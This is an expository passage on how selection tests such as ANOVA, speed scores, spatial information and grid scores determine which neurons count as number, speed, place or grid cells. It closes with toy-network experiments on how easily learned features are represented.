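These results come from simulated cells, so they show what the methods can recover but not how many real cells earlier searches missed. The method of maximally informative dimensions also assumes that only a few directions affect the cell, and for a given number of spikes, its expected error with two filters is about twice the error with one.

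### Number neurons in monkeys

Researchers also disagree about how real neurons respond to number. Andreas Nieder's laboratory has reported neurons with bell-shaped tuning to the number of items in view, each peaking at its own number. Another group found neurons whose firing only rose or only fell as the number increased.

In *A Labeled-Line Code for Small and Large Numerosities*, Nieder and Merten recorded from the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, in two monkeys. On each trial, the monkey saw a set of dots for half a second, remembered the number for a second, and released a lever when a later display had the same number of dots. The sixteen numbers tested were 1 and the even numbers from 2 to 30. Using an ANOVA at the 1 percent level, they selected 150 of 519 neurons (29 percent) whose firing varied with the number of dots while the dots were visible. The firing also had to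 show no significant effect of the type of display, since some displays kept the total area or the density of the dots constant.

Nieder and Merten then gave each neuron a preferred number, the one that evoked the most spikes. The preferred numbers covered the whole range, with 1 the most common, and Nieder and Merten concluded that all the number-selective neurons had peaked curves. The labeling doesn't support that conclusion, because a neuron whose firing only rises would also get a preferred number, 30. The preferred numbers from the two halves of the trials correlated at 0.80, which shows that the labels are reliable but not that the curves are peaked, since a rising neuron would also get the same label from both halves.

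Their evidence on width is stronger. They measured each average tuning curve at half its height and divided the distance between the two edges by the lower edge. The mean was about 1.2, so the upper edge was a little over twice the lower one. If the neurons labeled 1 or 30 were monotonic, with slopes at various places, their average curves should have been broad. The curves were narrower than the mean, at 0.80 for neurons labeled 1 and 1.04 for those labeled 30. However, only one side of a peak is visible at the ends of the range, so these widths depend on the fitted curve. Labels 26, 28 and 30 were also slightly over-represented while the dots were on the screen, and a few of the neurons with those labels could be rising neurons.

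In *Monotonic Coding of Numerosity in Macaque Lateral Intraparietal Area*, Roitman, Brannon and Platt (2007) recorded 57 neurons from the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), toward the back of the brain. Each LIP neuron responds to things in a particular part of the visual field, called its receptive field. The researchers located each neuron's receptive field, then showed 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 dots inside it. The monkey only had to look at a target on the opposite side of the screen and didn't have to judge the number of dots, but that number predicted how much juice it would get.

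An ANOVA at the 5 percent level selected 35 of the 57 neurons. Of these, 30 responded most strongly to 2 or 32. If peaks had been spread evenly over the five numbers, about 14 neurons would have peaked at 2 or 32. Roitman and colleagues also fitted a straight line to each neuron's firing rate against the logarithm of the number. The slope was significantly positive in 14 neurons and significantly negative in 17.

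A third experiment helps separate the possible causes. In *Spatial Neuronal Integration Supports a Global Representation of Visual Numerosity*, Viswanathan and Nieder mapped the receptive fields of neurons in the prefrontal cortex and in the ventral intraparietal area (VIP), a neighbor of LIP. They then showed one to five dots at the center of gaze, whether or not a neuron's receptive field lay there.

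| | Nieder and Merten | Viswanathan and Nieder | Roitman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | Prefrontal cortex | Prefrontal cortex and VIP | LIP |
| Numbers shown | 16 numbers from 1 to 30 | 1 to 5 | 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 |
| Task | Match the number | Match the number or the color | Look at a target; number predicts reward |
| Test | ANOVA, 1 percent level | ANOVA, 1 percent level | ANOVA, 5 percent level, and linear regression |
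| Neurons selected | 150 of 519 (29%) | 52 of 389 (13%) prefrontal, 36 of 338 (11%) in VIP | 35 of 57 (61%) by ANOVA, 31 of 57 (54%) by regression |
| Reported shape | Bell-shaped | Bell-shaped | Mostly monotonic |

The statistical test accounts for only a small part of the difference. All three studies used ANOVA, which doesn't favor either shape, and 30 of the 35 LIP neurons still peaked at the ends of the range. Regression alone would have exaggerated the pattern by counting the other five as monotonic, because they all had a significant slope as well as an intermediate peak.

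The spacing of the numbers tested in LIP doesn't explain the result either. Suppose an LIP neuron responded most to 8 dots, and its tuning curve was a Gaussian on a logarithmic scale with the width typical of the prefrontal neurons. Its response to 4 or 16 dots would be only about 12 percent of its response to 8, so the peak would have been obvious in a comparison of 4, 8 and 16.

Sharp peaks at 1, just outside the range of 2 to 32, would not explain the LIP neurons whose firing fell as the number increased. Their firing declined gradually over the whole range, with an average correlation of −0.82 with the logarithm of the number. A neuron that peaks at 1 would also fall between 2 and 32, and 1 was the most common preferred number in the prefrontal cortex. But the prefrontal neurons that preferred 1 had narrow curves, so their firing would already be well below half its peak at two dots.

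One part of the selection rule could still have removed monotonic neurons from the prefrontal sample. If a neuron partly follows the total area of the dots, its firing will tend to rise with number, but the rule excludes it if the type of display significantly affects its firing. The rule resembles the one that Zhang and Wu re-examined in an artificial network. In the 14 LIP neurons for which the researchers mixed all the control displays, number still had an effect after they accounted for the number of lit pixels, dot size, density and color, so the neurons' firing did not simply reflect area. Those whose firing rose with number fired about 15 more spikes per second for red dots than for green or blue ones, so a rule that excluded every effect of color might have discarded some of them.

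The brain area is a likelier explanation. In several models of counting, an early stage adds up the items and a later stage turns the total into peaks at particular numbers. Roitman and colleagues suggest that LIP contains the early stage and that the neurons in Nieder's recordings receive its output. Findings in other species partly fit this picture. *Categorical Representation of Numerosity in the Pigeon Entopallium* reports neurons in a visual area of the pigeon brain whose firing roughly rises or falls with number. *Numerosity tuning in human association cortices and local image contrast representations* reports peaked responses in human association cortex and responses to image contrast in early visual cortex.

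Yet brain area can't be the whole explanation, because Nieder and Earl Miller had earlier recorded from LIP too. Roitman and colleagues report that number affected 10 of the 77 neurons in that earlier study, and that the responses of those 10 peaked at particular numbers. The dots in that study appeared near the center of gaze, whereas LIP receptive fields usually lie off to one side. Roitman and colleagues suggest that this is why so few neurons passed the test for an effect of number.

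Viswanathan and Nieder's results support that suggestion about proportions, but they don't support extending it to the shape of tuning curves. In the prefrontal cortex, 26 percent of neurons whose receptive fields covered the dots were selective for number, compared with 14 percent of those with receptive fields elsewhere and 7 percent of those with no measurable receptive field. The selective neurons in all three groups had peaked tuning curves of about the same width. Placing the dots outside the receptive field therefore reduces the number of cells that pass the test without changing the shape of their curves, at least in the prefrontal cortex and VIP. None of these experiments tested this directly in LIP by moving the dots in and out of neurons' receptive fields.

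Task and training may also affect the shape of the tuning curves. Nieder and Merten cite earlier work in which monkeys compared the frequencies of two vibrations on the skin, and their prefrontal neurons had only monotonic curves. The same area can evidently use either shape. A simulation by Tom Verguts suggested that judging which of two quantities is larger favors monotonic units, while judging whether they are equal favors peaks. Peaks don't require long training on number, since *Neuronal correlates of a visual "sense of number"* reports them in the prefrontal cortex and VIP of monkeys that had never learned to discriminate number. But those monkeys were matching the colors of dots, so the experiment doesn't rule out every effect of the task.

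Even the direction of a monotonic curve can depend on which part of the recording the researcher analyzes. Just after the dots appeared, all the number-sensitive LIP neurons fired more for larger numbers. After another 40 to 60 milliseconds, some of them, the "falling" neurons, began to fire less for larger numbers. Roitman and colleagues averaged firing over 400 milliseconds, beginning 50 milliseconds after the dots appeared. If they had analyzed only the first few tens of milliseconds of the response, they would have reported only rising neurons.

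None of these tests selects neurons for their effect on behavior. When monkeys made mistakes, Nieder and Merten's neurons fired about 30 percent less at their preferred numbers, as expected if the monkeys relied on them, but a lapse of attention could also reduce both firing and accuracy. *Pharmacological inactivation does not support a unique causal role for intraparietal sulcus* provides more direct evidence, from temporarily silencing VIP or LIP with drugs. The monkeys got worse at judging number, but also at judging color. The number neurons in these areas may still contribute to counting, perhaps alongside others in the prefrontal cortex, but the result gives no reason to think the areas serve number in particular.

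### Speed cells

The entorhinal cortex, which lies next to the hippocampus and contributes to navigation, contains cells that fire faster when the animal runs faster. Emilio Kropff and colleagues described these speed cells in 2015. They identified them using a speed score, which is the Pearson correlation between a cell's firing rate and the animal's running speed at each moment, and many later studies adopted their criterion.

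To decide which scores are high enough, researchers compare them with chance. They shift the record of the animal's speed in time so that it no longer matches the spikes, then recompute the correlation, and repeat this many times. *Visual landmarks sharpen grid cell metric and confer context specificity to neurons*, a study of mice, used shifts of at least 20 seconds and required a cell's score to exceed 95 percent of the shifted scores. Researchers shift the record rather than fully shuffle it because shuffling would destroy the gradual changes in speed and make chance correlations look smaller than they are.

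The resulting thresholds can be very low. *Cell type, sub-region, and layer-specific speed representation in the hippocampal–entorhinal circuit* uses the 99th percentile of the shuffled scores, which was 0.091. Squaring this gives 0.008, so a straight-line relation with speed may account for less than 1 percent of the moment-to-moment variation in a "speed cell's" firing. Scores are low partly because firing over short intervals is noisy, so even a cell with strong average tuning can have a modest score. *Primacy of vision shapes behavioral strategies and neural substrates of spatial navigation*, a study of marmosets, requires a score above 0.3, or about 9 percent of the variation, so a cell can qualify as a speed cell under one study's threshold but not the other's.

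Proportions are therefore hard to compare across studies, but a single study can apply the same rule to several areas. *Angular and linear speed cells in the parahippocampal circuits* classifies 16.7 percent of cells in the medial entorhinal cortex as speed cells, and about 20 percent in two areas that send signals to it. Speed coding is evidently not specific to the entorhinal cortex.

The speed score has the limits of any correlation, and it also depends on how often the animal moves at each speed. Suppose a cell responds to five increasing speeds like unit B, with responses of 0, 1, 2, 1 and 0. Its speed score is zero if the animal spends equal time at each speed. If the animal instead spends 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5 percent of its time at those speeds, the score is 0.51 before any noise. The cell now counts as a positive speed cell because the animal seldom ran fast enough to show that the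 response falls at higher speeds. Researchers usually discard periods below 2 or 3 centimeters per second to exclude rest, which also changes the distribution of speeds and therefore the score.

A curve can describe a cell's response to speed more fully than a straight line. *Electrophysiological Properties of the Medial Mammillary Bodies across the Sleep–Wake Cycle* fitted one to cells in the mammillary bodies, a structure deep in the brain that belongs to the same memory system. Firing was significantly correlated with running speed in 305 of 543 units. For 84 of these, or 28 percent, a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve that levels off at both ends) fitted better than a straight line, so these cells respond to changes in speed mainly over part of the range. But a sigmoid is still monotonic, and all 84 units had already shown a correlation. The second test described the selected cells in more detail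 but could not recover cells with bell-shaped responses that the correlation had missed.

A correlation test can also select cells that speed doesn't affect. If an animal slows down near the walls, for example, a cell that fires only in the middle of the enclosure will have a positive speed score. *Cell type, sub-region, and layer-specific speed representation in the hippocampal–entorhinal circuit* acknowledges that its speed cells may also carry information about place or head direction. According to the review *Navigational Strategies and Their Neural Correlates*, many speed cells in the hippocampus turned out to be place cells whose firing also varied with speed, while those in the entorhinal cortex formed a separate population.

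A model-based test addresses this by fitting several variables at once. The researcher predicts a cell's firing from place and head direction, adds speed, and counts the cell as a speed cell only if the prediction improves on held-out data. Roitman and colleagues did a version of this test, without held-out data, by adding number to a regression that already contained the visual properties of the dots. If the model fits a flexible curve for speed, the test doesn't favor monotonic cells. It still can't separate variables that always changed together in the experiment.

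Researchers must also choose how to align firing and speed in time. The review notes that some speed cells start firing faster before the animal speeds up, so they seem to signal upcoming speed. A score that pairs each firing rate with the speed at the same instant will underrate these cells. Pairing each firing rate with the speed a fraction of a second later would raise their scores.

### Which cells and stimuli enter the data

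A statistical test can only select from the cells that were recorded. In 2005, Bruno Olshausen and David Field argued that the standard picture of V1 rests on a biased sample. Electrodes pick up large, active cells most easily, and researchers tend to keep the cells that respond to the bars, spots and gratings they use while searching. Cells that rarely fire or that need a more complicated pattern seldom enter the data. Simple models may therefore agree with V1 recordings partly because of the choice of cells and stimuli for which those models work.

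The number studies use both kinds of filter. Viswanathan and Nieder did not screen cells before recording, which avoids one source of bias. But they analyzed only 389 of the 1,186 prefrontal neurons they recorded, because a neuron needed enough trials in both tasks and an average of at least one spike per second. These requirements are reasonable, since a tuning curve based on a handful of spikes would be mostly noise, but they mean that "13 percent of neurons" refers only to neurons that were active and recorded for long enough. If quiet neurons respond to only a few stimuli, a minimum firing rate will remove some of the most selective cells.

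A narrow set of stimuli can miss what a cell responds to. Natural images are more varied, but they make it harder to work out which property of the image caused the response. Spike-triggered methods give trustworthy results with Gaussian noise but can fail badly with photographs, as the simulated simple cell showed.

Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, use "digital twins", networks trained to predict the responses of recorded neurons, to test far more images than a conventional experiment can. They argue that conventional experiments, which use hundreds or thousands of images, may underestimate how interpretable single neurons are because they often leave out the image a neuron responds to most strongly. They ran 1.2 million photographs through the twins of 438 neurons in V1 and 205 in V4, a later visual area, and for each neuron took the 15 images with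 the highest predicted response and the 15 with the lowest.

A language model then wrote a short description of what each set had in common, and an image generator made new pictures from the descriptions. In V4, pictures of the preferred features drove 96 percent of the neurons above the 95th percentile of their responses to natural images, compared with about 10 percent for randomly chosen photographs. Pictures of the suppressing features pushed 98 percent of V4 neurons below the 5th percentile, but only 56 percent of V1 neurons, perhaps because some of what suppresses V1 neurons is hard to describe in words.

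These results answer Olshausen and Field's criticism only where it concerns stimuli. The digital twins model neurons that an electrode had already picked up, so they leave out the cells missing from the recordings. The researchers also checked the new pictures on the twins rather than on the monkeys, so an error in a twin could affect both the search and the check. The descriptions are also based on only the strongest and weakest responses of each neuron. If a neuron had a bell-shaped curve for size, its top images might all show medium-sized objects, while its bottom images mixed very small and very large ones. A description of the top images would be accurate, but only the responses in between would show how the firing rises and falls with size.

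## Place cells and the tests that define them

Researchers have run several tests for place cells on the same recordings. For number and speed, they have mostly applied the competing tests to different recordings, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the test.

A place cell is a neuron in the hippocampus that fires mainly when the animal is in a particular part of its surroundings, called the cell's place field. John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported such cells in rats in 1971. To find a place field, researchers draw a firing map. They split the floor or track into small bins, count the cell's spikes in each bin, and divide by the time the animal spent there. Without dividing by time, a spot where the rat sat for a minute could look like a place field. The map is a tuning curve for location, and a place field is a peak in it. Many recent studies use calcium imaging, which films a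 protein that brightens when a cell fires, so their maps show average brightness instead of firing rate.

### Scoring a firing map

The most common score for a firing map comes from Skaggs, McNaughton and colleagues, in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Deciphering the Hippocampal Code* (1992). It measures how much a single spike tells an observer about where the animal is:

information per spike = Σ pᵢ · (rᵢ / r̄) · log₂(rᵢ / r̄)

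Here, pᵢ is the share of time the animal spends in bin i, rᵢ is the firing rate there, and r̄ is the overall rate. Multiplying the result by r̄ gives bits per second. The formula is the mutual information between location and firing for a moment so short that the cell fires at most once. Each spike conveys one bit if the cell fires evenly over half the floor and never elsewhere, and two bits if it fires evenly over only a quarter.

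Suppose a rat spends equal time in four sections of a track, and a cell fires at 0, 1, 6 and 1 spikes per second in them. The overall rate is 2, so the ratios rᵢ / r̄ are 0, 0.5, 3 and 0.5. The four terms of the sum are 0, −0.125, 1.19 and −0.125, which add up to 0.94 bits per spike. If the cell fires 2 extra spikes per second everywhere, the rates become 2, 3, 8 and 3. The differences between sections are the same, but the score falls to 0.22. The result of an ANOVA would not change if the scatter between laps stayed the same.

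A cell can score high without having a place field. For example, a cell whose rate climbs along the track, with 0, 1, 3 and 4 spikes per second, scores 0.59 bits. A cell that fires only one spike in the whole session scores 2 bits on this track, because that spike can fall in only one section.

Shuffle tests guard against such accidents. Skaggs and colleagues made 100 time shifts like those in the speed-cell studies and required the real score to be at least 2.29 standard deviations above the average shifted score. The cell with one spike fails because it scores 2 bits after every shift. The test depends on the rat running unevenly, because if it ran laps at a constant speed, a shift would move a place field along the track without flattening it.

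Many researchers add a field threshold, which requires several neighboring bins to exceed a set level and often limits the width of the field. Others add a stability test, which correlates the maps from the two halves of the session, or the maps from odd- and even-numbered laps. This test excludes cells that fired only a single burst during the session.

There is no standard test for place cells. *Evaluating place cell detection methods in Rats and Humans* (Zhang, Donoghue and colleagues, 2026) lists the criteria used in 22 rodent studies. Eighteen used spatial information, but some compared it with shuffled data and others with fixed cutoffs, which ranged from 0.25 to 0.5 bits per spike.

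The share of cells that pass can also change much more than the information they carry. When Skaggs and colleagues had rats run a maze with the lights on and off, the share that passed fell from 35 percent in the light to 20 percent in the dark, while the average information per second fell by only 15 percent.

### Four tests on the same cells

In *Choice of method of place cell classification determines the population of cells*, Grijseels, Shaw and colleagues (2021) applied four published tests to simulated and real cells.

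| Method | A cell passes if | Varied simulated cells | Real cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | its spatial information is in the top 5% of its own shuffles | 65.6% | 47.0% |
| Peak | the highest point of its map is in the top 1% of its own shuffles | 40.2% | 34.5% |
| Stability | its maps from the two halves of the session match better than 95% of comparisons with other cells | 27.8% | 16.5% |
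| Combination | it has a field 20 to 120 cm wide, at least four times brighter inside than outside, is active on at least 20% of laps, and under 5% of its shuffles also qualify | 10.2% | 3.9% |

They began with simulations in which they knew which cells were place cells. Each data set had 20 place cells, with bell-shaped fields 50 centimeters wide on a 200-centimeter track, and 80 cells with only noise. The Peak and Information methods found nearly all the place cells and misclassified about 1 and 5 percent of the noise cells as place cells. Those error rates reflect the cutoffs in the table.

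The Combination method never classified a noise cell as a place cell, but it found at most 79 percent of the place cells, and fewer than half if the mouse ran only ten laps. It missed every field narrower than 40 centimeters or wider than 160, and did much worse when cells had more than two fields. The Stability method found the place cells but misclassified more noise cells as the number of laps grew, reaching 24 percent of them at 100 laps. With four noise cells for every place cell, nearly half of the cells it identified at 100 laps would be false positives. A strain of mice that runs less than others could therefore appear to have fewer place cells under either method.

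The varied cells in the table come from a further simulation of 100 cells, each with a random field width and height. The simulation also varied how often each field appeared and how much it moved between laps. Six times as many of these cells passed the Information method's test as passed the Combination method's, although every pair of methods agreed more often than expected by chance.

The real recordings came from the hippocampus of four mice running through a virtual corridor with their heads fixed in place. In eight sessions, the Information method accepted twelve times as many cells as the Combination method. Only 1.1 percent of cells passed all four tests.

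Grijseels and colleagues conclude that the methods select largely independent populations, because only Peak and Information overlapped significantly more than chance. Their percentages suggest that the other populations overlap too. For each of the Peak, Stability and Combination tests, about 80 percent of the cells that passed also passed the Information test, compared with 47 percent of all cells. Every pair of methods shared 1.6 to 2.1 times as many cells as expected by chance, a rough estimate based on multiplying the average pass rates. With only eight sessions, a real overlap can easily miss significance. The stricter tests seem to select different subsets of the cells that pass the Information test. For instance, fewer than a third of the Combination cells passed the Stability test.

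Some of the disagreement comes from details that few readers would notice. The Stability method rejected cells whose fields moved, appeared or vanished between the two halves of the session. Comparing odd with even laps would have kept many of them. The Combination method shuffles the recording in chunks. When Grijseels and colleagues replaced this shuffle with the Peak method's time shift and kept the other criteria, the share of cells that passed rose from 3.9 to 14.8 percent. They had also left out the Combination method's original preprocessing because it rejected every cell in their data.

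They recommend the Peak method for most experiments and want the field to agree on one method. They also advise researchers to try their chosen test on simulated cells first, using the running patterns they expect from their own animals. The advice on simulation seems the most useful. The Peak method made fewer false detections than the Information method mainly because its cutoff was 1 percent instead of 5, and nobody knows which of the real cells should count as place cells.

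### Rats and humans

Researchers can record single neurons in people when surgeons have implanted electrodes to locate the source of epilepsy. Zhang and colleagues found 11 such studies of place-related firing. Eight used ANOVA and none used spatial information, so a difference between human and rat place cells could come from the choice of test.

Zhang and colleagues ran both tests on rats and humans. The rat data came from four animals running back and forth on a 250-centimeter track for water, with more than 3,000 neurons for each direction. The human data came from 306 neurons in 19 patients, who learned where four objects were while a computer moved them along a virtual track. The table combines the percentages that Zhang and colleagues report for cells passing one test or both.

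| Cells that pass | Rats | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| ANOVA, compared with shuffles | 83.5% | 14.1% |
| Spatial information, compared with shuffles | 74.0% | 15.5% |
| Spatial information above 0.25 bits | 66.9% | 10.1% |
| ANOVA and the shuffle test for information | 69.4% | 12.1% |
| ANOVA and the 0.25-bit cutoff | 57.5% | 1.0% |

The choice of test doesn't explain why researchers find fewer place cells in humans. The gap is large in every row, and would be only slightly smaller, at 67 percent against 14, if each species were given its customary test. But the choice strongly affects which human cells count as place cells. ANOVA and the fixed cutoff passed similar numbers of human cells but agreed on almost none of them. Both tests passed 1.0 percent of cells, compared with the 1.4 percent expected by chance.

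Simulations explain much of the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues simulated cells with a bell-shaped field and changed one property at a time. As they raised the background firing, spatial information fell steadily, as in the four-section example, while the ANOVA score dropped at first and then changed little. Moving the field from lap to lap, or silencing it on some laps, sharply lowered the ANOVA score but barely changed spatial information, because it is computed only from the average map. On a track of 50 bins, spatial information was highest for fields with a standard deviation of 2 to 3 bins, and the ANOVA score was highest for fields of 6 to 8.

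A study of human cells would therefore favor cells with little background firing, even unreliable ones, if it used the fixed cutoff, and broad fields that recur on every lap if it used ANOVA. Either study could report its result as a property of human place cells. The result of a fixed cutoff also depends on analysis settings, because dividing the track into more bins raises spatial information and smoothing the map lowers it. Zhang and colleagues recommend comparing each cell with its own shuffles, a method whose results changed much less when they varied these settings. However, their comparison may exaggerate how much the tests disagree in ordinary rodent work, because many rodent studies add a stability test that would remove the unreliable cells.

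Even after allowing for the test, the two species differ. Their scores overlap at the low end of both measures, but many rat cells scored very high on both, with ANOVA scores up to 400, while no human cell scored above 3.12. Only about one human cell in 300 exceeded 0.5 bits, the cutoff in several rodent studies. This could be a difference between species, but the rats walked on a real track and the patients sat still. Earlier rodent experiments found that virtual environments broaden place fields and that carrying an animal passively can weaken them. The patients were also ill, often on medication, and some of their electrodes were in the amygdala or cingulate cortex. Zhang and colleagues also dropped rat neurons that were active too rarely in the direction under study, but describe no such filter for the human ones.

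### Cells with several fields

O'Keefe's 1976 definition required a place cell to reach its maximum firing only when the rat was in a certain place. It didn't limit the cell to one field, but in the small boxes and short tracks of most experiments, researchers usually saw only one.

Place cells behaved differently in larger spaces. Park, Dvorak and Fenton (2011), in *Ensemble Place Codes in Hippocampus*, recorded from rats in a standard cylinder 76 centimeters across and in a box measuring 1.8 by 1.4 meters. In the larger box, place cells in three parts of the hippocampus had multiple fields. The box was still tiny compared with the distances many animals travel, and nearly all research on the subject had used small enclosures, as Eliav, Maimon and colleagues (2021) note in *Multiscale representation of very large environments in the hippocampus of flying bats*.

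Eliav and colleagues recorded from bats flying through a 200-meter tunnel. Single cells had several fields, which ranged from 0.6 to 32 meters in length across the population. They report that fields of the same cell could differ in size by a factor of 20. The Combination method accepts fields between 20 and 120 centimeters, which is only a sixfold range. Even if a researcher scaled up a rule like this for the tunnel, it would exclude some fields of a cell whose fields differ twentyfold.

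Spatial information works better as a test for multi-peaked cells. If a cell fires at one rate inside its fields and never outside them, its score depends only on the share of time the animal spends in the fields. A cell with ten fields that together cover a tenth of the tunnel scores 3.3 bits, the same as a cell with one field of that total length. A multi-peaked cell can therefore pass the test, but its score doesn't show whether it has one peak or several.

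Several findings suggest that the extra fields are more than noise. According to the Weizmann Institute's *New neuronal code found in bats navigating extra large spaces*, the pattern was present on the bats' first day in the tunnel, in both wild-born and lab-born animals. In a simulation, a code with many fields of different sizes was about as accurate as the traditional code in small spaces and far more efficient in large ones. *Fragmented replay of very large environments in the hippocampus of bats* (2025) adds evidence from rest and sleep, when the hippocampus replays sequences of place-cell firing at high speed. Individual cells fired several times in a single replay, consistent with their having several fields. Keeping only each cell's strongest field would have made most of that firing look like errors.

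The size of the enclosure thus also acts as a selection criterion, much as a narrow range of numbers can make a bell-shaped neuron look monotonic. More broadly, Jeffery (2024) argues in *The mosaic structure of the mammalian cognitive map* that experiments in small single spaces suggested the brain has one map that preserves distances and directions, while evidence from larger and more complex spaces points to a patchwork of fragments at different scales.

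Grid cells, in the neighboring entorhinal cortex, by definition have many fields, which form a triangular lattice across the floor. Researchers identify these cells with a grid score. To compute it, they slide a copy of the firing map over the original and record the correlation at every offset, which produces a second map showing how the pattern repeats. They then rotate this second map and correlate it with the unrotated version. A triangular lattice matches itself after a turn of 60 or 120 degrees but not after 30, 90 or 150. The usual score is the lower of the correlations at 60 and 120 degrees minus the highest of the other three. A cell with a dozen irregularly spaced fields gets a low score, even if those fields are reliable.

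### Position information in cells that fail the tests

Spatial cells without a grid pattern are common. *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks* (2018) cites a 2017 study by Geoffrey Diehl and colleagues in which they made up a large portion of the neurons in two layers of the rat entorhinal cortex. Also in 2017, Kiah Hardcastle and colleagues classified entorhinal cells with a model-based test, of the kind that also helps with speed cells, that didn't require a map of a particular shape. This method classified most of the cells, whereas scores for predefined patterns had left most unclassified. Many of the newly classified cells responded to a mixture of variables.

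Fabio Stefanini and colleagues found something similar when they trained decoders to estimate the position of freely moving mice from the activity of hundreds of hippocampal cells. Cells that had failed the test for place cells still carried information about position, and a cell's individual tuning only partly predicted how much it contributed to the decoder.

In the recordings of Grijseels and colleagues, the cells that passed the Stability or Combination test conveyed no more information about position than the cells that failed it. Many of the rejected cells would have passed the Peak and Information tests. Grijseels and colleagues add that all four methods would exclude a cell whose activity climbs steadily along the track, even though it is informative. That is doubtful for the Information method, since the climbing cell in the four-section example scored 0.59 bits and would probably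 score higher than its shuffled data if the animal ran unevenly.

Luo, Mok and Love (2024), in *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, go further and question whether the named cell types are useful at all. They placed a camera at 289 points in a virtual room, took 24 views from each, and passed the images through neural networks built to recognize objects. They then trained linear probes to predict the camera's location, heading and distance from the nearest wall. The probes did far better than guessing on locations outside their training data, even when the networks had random weights.

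Many units in these networks met neuroscience criteria for place cells, head-direction cells (which fire when an animal faces a certain way), or border cells (which fire near walls). Luo and colleagues removed the units that scored highest on each criterion and trained new probes on the rest. The error barely changed, even when they removed a large share of the units, and removing random units had about the same effect. Removing the units with the largest probe weights raised the error more, but the probes could still recover position.

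This is good evidence that the scores don't pick out the units that matter most to a probe, but weaker evidence about function. The researchers trained a new probe after each removal, so it could use information elsewhere in the network. A brain area that had come to rely on place cells might not adapt so easily. Luo and colleagues also didn't test whether removing the units affected object recognition, the only task the trained networks were built for.

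### The case for keeping the cell types

In the reviews published with *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, one reviewer defends names like "place cell", arguing that the term means only that a cell fires in certain places and doesn't imply that the cell exists for navigation. On this view, finding such units in a vision network would be an interesting fact about place cells, not a reason to drop the term.

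The reviewer also doubts that the units are comparable to real place cells. The criteria were looser than those common in animal research and didn't include spatial information. Most of the tuned units depended on the direction of view, unlike many cells in the hippocampus. Another reviewer notes that place and head-direction cells persist in darkness, which a network that works only from images can't explain. The maze experiment by Skaggs and colleagues supports this, since a fifth of the cells still passed with the lights off.

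Luo and colleagues reply that they meant the networks as a null model, not as a model of the brain. If a system with no spatial purpose produces cells that meet the criteria, then meeting the criteria is not enough to show a special role in navigation. That argument holds, and the random networks strengthen it. But it does not show that place cells in the brain lack such a role. To show that, researchers would have to find that real cells do no better than the null model on the same measures.

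The reviewer cites two intervention experiments that Luo and colleagues had not discussed as evidence that place cells play a role in behavior. In 2015, Gaetan de Lavilléon and colleagues gave sleeping mice a rewarding brain stimulation whenever a particular place cell fired. After waking, the mice headed for that cell's place field. In 2020, Nick Robinson and colleagues activated place cells that normally fired at a rewarded spot in a virtual corridor, and the mice began to lick as if they had reached it. Both teams used the place fields to predict what the mice would do.

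Sorting cells can also reveal structure that is hard to see in a mixed population. Grid cells come in groups called modules, each with its own spacing. Because a module's pattern repeats in two directions, its activity traces out a torus, the surface of a ring, as the animal moves. Bjerke, Schott and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Neural Coding on Latent Manifolds by Sharing Features and Dividing Ensembles*, explain that researchers can see these tori only after separating the modules. An ordinary two-dimensional map of position might fit the whole population, but it would hide how the cells are grouped. Their method learns the groups from the activity while it fits the tuning curves, so researchers don't need a grid score to choose the cells beforehand.

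## Experiments on networks whose features are known

Nobody knows which cells in a hippocampus should count as place cells, or exactly which features a language model has, so it is hard to tell how much a criterion misses. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a small network on features they choose, or by generating artificial activations from a list of features. They can then compare the results of an analysis with the known features.

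### An easy feature and a hard one

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a four-layer network on strings of 32 zeros and ones. One output had to copy a particular input, which is the easy feature. Another had to indicate whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. This feature is hard because knowing any three of the four inputs doesn't help predict the answer. The other 27 inputs were noise. After training, the network computed both features correctly for new strings.

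The two features play the same part at the end of the network, since each output is a weighted sum of the activations in the last hidden layer. But in that layer, the easy feature explained over 50 percent of the variance and the hard one only about 5 percent, as Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, report. To calculate such figures, the researchers predict every unit's activation from the feature alone and compute R² for the whole layer on held-out data. For a feature that is present half the time, R² depends on the distance between the average activations with the feature (m₁) and without it (m₀):

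R² = ‖m₁ − m₀‖² / (4 · total variance)

A tenfold gap in variance is therefore only about a threefold gap in distance, and the output can compensate with larger weights.

Interventions showed that the network used both features. Shifting the activations along m₁ − m₀ for the hard feature could flip the hard answer for every test string, and the easy answer changed only when the shift was extremely large. The same method worked for the easy feature. The hard answer flipped after a smaller shift than the easy answer did, as the shorter distance would suggest.

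Part of the gap comes from the order in which the network learned the features. Before training, a linear readout could already recover the easy feature with at least 98 percent accuracy, and the network learned it almost at once. The variance it explained kept growing while the network was learning the hard feature. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still explained more variance.

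The rest of the gap seems to arise because a network can compute a hard feature in several ways. For example, it can work out whether exactly one of X and Y is true by checking for "at least one, but not both", or for "X without Y, or Y without X". These routes have different intermediate results, and the final answer doesn't explain all the variance that those results add. The researchers therefore measured the variance explained by every pattern of the inputs relevant to the hard feature. The gap remained large when the network had learned both features together, but disappeared, and in some cases reversed slightly, when it had learned the hard one first.

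Frequency also mattered, as features present in 10 percent of the strings explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in half of them. Part of the difference follows from the formula. Its factor of 1/4 is the value of p(1 − p) when p, the fraction of strings containing the feature, is one half. At 10 percent the factor falls to 0.09, so a feature with the same distance explains only 36 percent as much variance. In small transformers, the variance a feature explained also depended on its position in the output and on how many values it could take.

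An easy feature doesn't always account for more of the variance in a network's representations than a hard one. When the network was trained with the common optimizer Adam and moderate dropout, which silences random units during training, the hard feature accounted for slightly more. Residual networks, whose layers add updates to a running total as transformers do, represented an object's shape more strongly than its color, although they learned color faster. In a task with three objects per image, they represented color more strongly instead. A feature's share of the variance therefore depends on details of training that need not affect the network's answers.

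### Consequences for PCA and for comparing networks

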